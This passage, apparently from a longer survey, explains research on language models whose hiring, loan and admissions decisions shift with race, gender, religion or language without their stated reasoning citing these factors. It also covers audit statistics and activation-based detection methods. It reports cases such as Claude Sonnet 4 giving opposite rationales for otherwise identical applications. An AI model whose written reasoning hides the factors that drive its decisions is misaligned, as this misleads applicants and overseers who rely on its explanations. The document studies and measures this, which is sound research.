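Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that systematically change a model's decisions but that it doesn't give as reasons. They call such a factor an unverbalised bias. Their search works in five steps:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might affect a decision, without seeing the tested model's answers.
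2. A second language model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it. A third checks that nothing else important has changed.
3. The tested model judges the original applications. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the program drops that factor.
4. The tested model judges the paired versions, starting with about 200 applications and adding more in stages. A statistical test checks whether the factor affects its decisions.
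5. The program looks at the pairs on which the decision flipped, and drops the factor if the model cited it in more than 30% of them.

The check in the second step removed 42% of the proposed factors. For example, it removed résumé length because the longer versions also described more achievements.

The fourth step uses McNemar's test, which ignores all pairs with the same decision on both versions. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the factor, and c the number in which it accepts only the other version. The usual form of the test computes

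(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs that differ only in the candidate's gender. It accepts only the woman in 60 pairs and only the man in 30, so its acceptance rate is 3 percentage points higher for women. The formula gives 9.3, and chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 500 tests. That is significant at the usual 5% threshold for a single test. Testing 100 factors will produce some false positives, so the method divides the threshold by the number of factors. The threshold for each factor becomes one in 2,000, which this result does not meet.

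To check the search, the team instructed a model to favour certain loan applicants. The search found the preference in 34 of 40 tests where the team told the model to hide it, and correctly excluded it in all 40 where they told the model to state it openly. The search can still miss a real bias if the first language model doesn't propose the factor.

### Results for seven models

The team tested seven models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how many of them had each unverbalised bias.

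| The model favoured | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Black or other minority applicants | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Applicants from a minority religion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal writing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge of Spanish | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured the minority group, as in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this.

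They use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. An employer might have a good reason to prefer someone who speaks Spanish, and the search can't determine whether a factor should count. In a follow-up with four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. This suggests the models may have been responding partly to ethnicity, though the follow-up used only 200 pairs per language and didn't correct for multiple tests.

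A model's stated reasoning can make opposite decisions look equally sensible. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither response cited religion. Across all the pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

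In another pair, the applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged this income as implausible for a janitor and possibly fraudulent when the application described him as Caucasian, but called it strong and approved the loan when the application described him as African American.

A single pair can't prove that religion or ethnicity changed the decision, because the models' answers varied somewhat at random. In the ethnicity test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6 percentage points more often over 1,490 pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues' figures imply that about 150 decisions flipped, roughly 120 in favour of the minority applicant and 30 against. If random flips are equally common in both directions, about 60 of the 150 were random, and ethnicity had no influence for the model to report in those cases. Ethnicity probably caused the other 90 or so,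 but the model cited it in only 1.7% of all the flipped cases.

### When models do mention the factor

Models often cited the tested factors. Excluding Grok, 83% of the factors missing from a model's final list were left out because the model cited them too often. For example, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points in one test, and the model cited it every time the decision flipped. The other 17% of missing factors had no significant effect.

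The same factor can appear often in written reasoning for one task and rarely for another. In a hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and 79% of the model's responses mentioned it. In the loan task, it raised approval by 2 to 5 points in three models, whose responses rarely mentioned it. So written reasoning can include a strong, respectable reason but omit a weaker one that would be harder to defend.

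Grok mentioned race and gender much more often than the other models. In a test of how race affected university admissions, Grok brought up race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It described one applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and counted this in her favour. In the loan task, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Such statements are not reliable, since Grok also approved women 2.1 points more often than men in that task, usually without citing gender.

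Training a model to reason at length may not make it more open about such influences. The team compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built from the same base, and found three unverbalised biases in each on the loan task. Reasoning models were more open in an earlier experiment that the team cites. They acknowledged the influence of a planted hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. But a hint like this is an explicit part of the prompt, and may be easier for a model to report than its response to a name.

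### Newer résumé audits

Language models' hiring bias has changed direction since the early chatbots. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white candidates by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. No later model significantly favoured white candidates or men, and most favoured Black candidates and women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

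A model with no average gap can still respond to names. In every later model, including GPT-5.4-mini, at least 547 pairs got different decisions for the two names. The researchers had set the models to give the same answer each time, so most of these differences probably came from the names, although two names associated with the same race might also have produced some. The audit can't show whether the models would have mentioned the names' influence, because it switched off their reasoning and allowed only one-word answers.

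The direction of the bias also depends on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés. Each model gave higher estimates for the male versions of the résumés, by 1% to 2.8% on average. Part of this gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions had the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested. When the prompt told the models to act as senior experts, this happened in only one.

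These models also wrote short rationales, which described women with more words about warmth and fewer about agency. Most of this difference came from the added descriptions. The name, title and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect on these word counts, even though they often affected the salary. Comparing the tone of the rationales would therefore have been a poor way to detect gender's effect on salary.

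Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that six small open models recommended women less strongly for jobs when the advertisement used words like "competitive", and non-white candidates less strongly when it stressed cultural fit. Their profiles stated each candidate's gender or race outright, which real résumés seldom do. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (November 2026), an audit of a cheaper kind of model that companies could use to screen large numbers of applicants, still found small biases, mainly through names.

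### Reading race and gender inside a model

Researchers who can see a model's internal calculations don't have to rely on what it writes. Each layer of a model represents each piece of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so that the activations for texts about men tend to lie further along it than those for texts about women.

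Karvonen and Marks found such directions by subtracting the average activations for one group from those for another. They then edited the activations while the model read a résumé. For one direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

In this formula, v is the original list of activations, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is how far v lies along u, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 2 and 6 and a candidate's value is 5, the edit changes the value to 4 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

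In four open models, the edits reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edits also reduced the preference for candidates from Howard and Morehouse, although the researchers had found the directions using separate examples that didn't involve colleges. This suggests the models had inferred race from the college and weren't just responding to its prestige or location.

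Edits to the activations of open models show that information about race was affecting decisions, which written reasoning had not revealed. But the researchers searched the written reasoning only of commercial models, so they didn't compare the two methods on the same model.

A model's activations may also differ between groups even when its decisions don't. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction that represents expertise in three small open models, by comparing sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by beginners. Pushing the activations along this direction changed hiring decisions. In one model, this raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 25%.

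The paper reports that race and gender shifted how strongly the models represented someone as an expert, even though hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups. If so, a bias that has no visible effect on one task might affect another. But the evidence is not entirely clear, since a caption in the paper describes the race and gender differences in another experiment as not significant. In one of the three models, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction used to compute those scores may not always represent expertise.

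A model can represent race or gender in its activations without using it to make a decision. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to guess a fact from the activations. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used probes on a small Llama model to guess the gender suggested by the name at the end of a user's message. The best probe was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect probe wouldn't prove bias, because the model might represent gender just to choose the right pronoun. Researchers would still have to edit the activations, or run a paired test, and see whether the decision changed.

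In a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, one model describes a set of activations in words and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether these descriptions reveal things that a model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the method to look for the point at which a model infers from indirect cues that someone is Colombian. Such a description could alert an auditor to an inference that the written reasoning leaves out, but like a probe, it doesn't show whether the model used that inference.

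All of these methods require access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally give their customers. An employer who uses a commercial model can still run a paired test by submitting the same résumé under different names.
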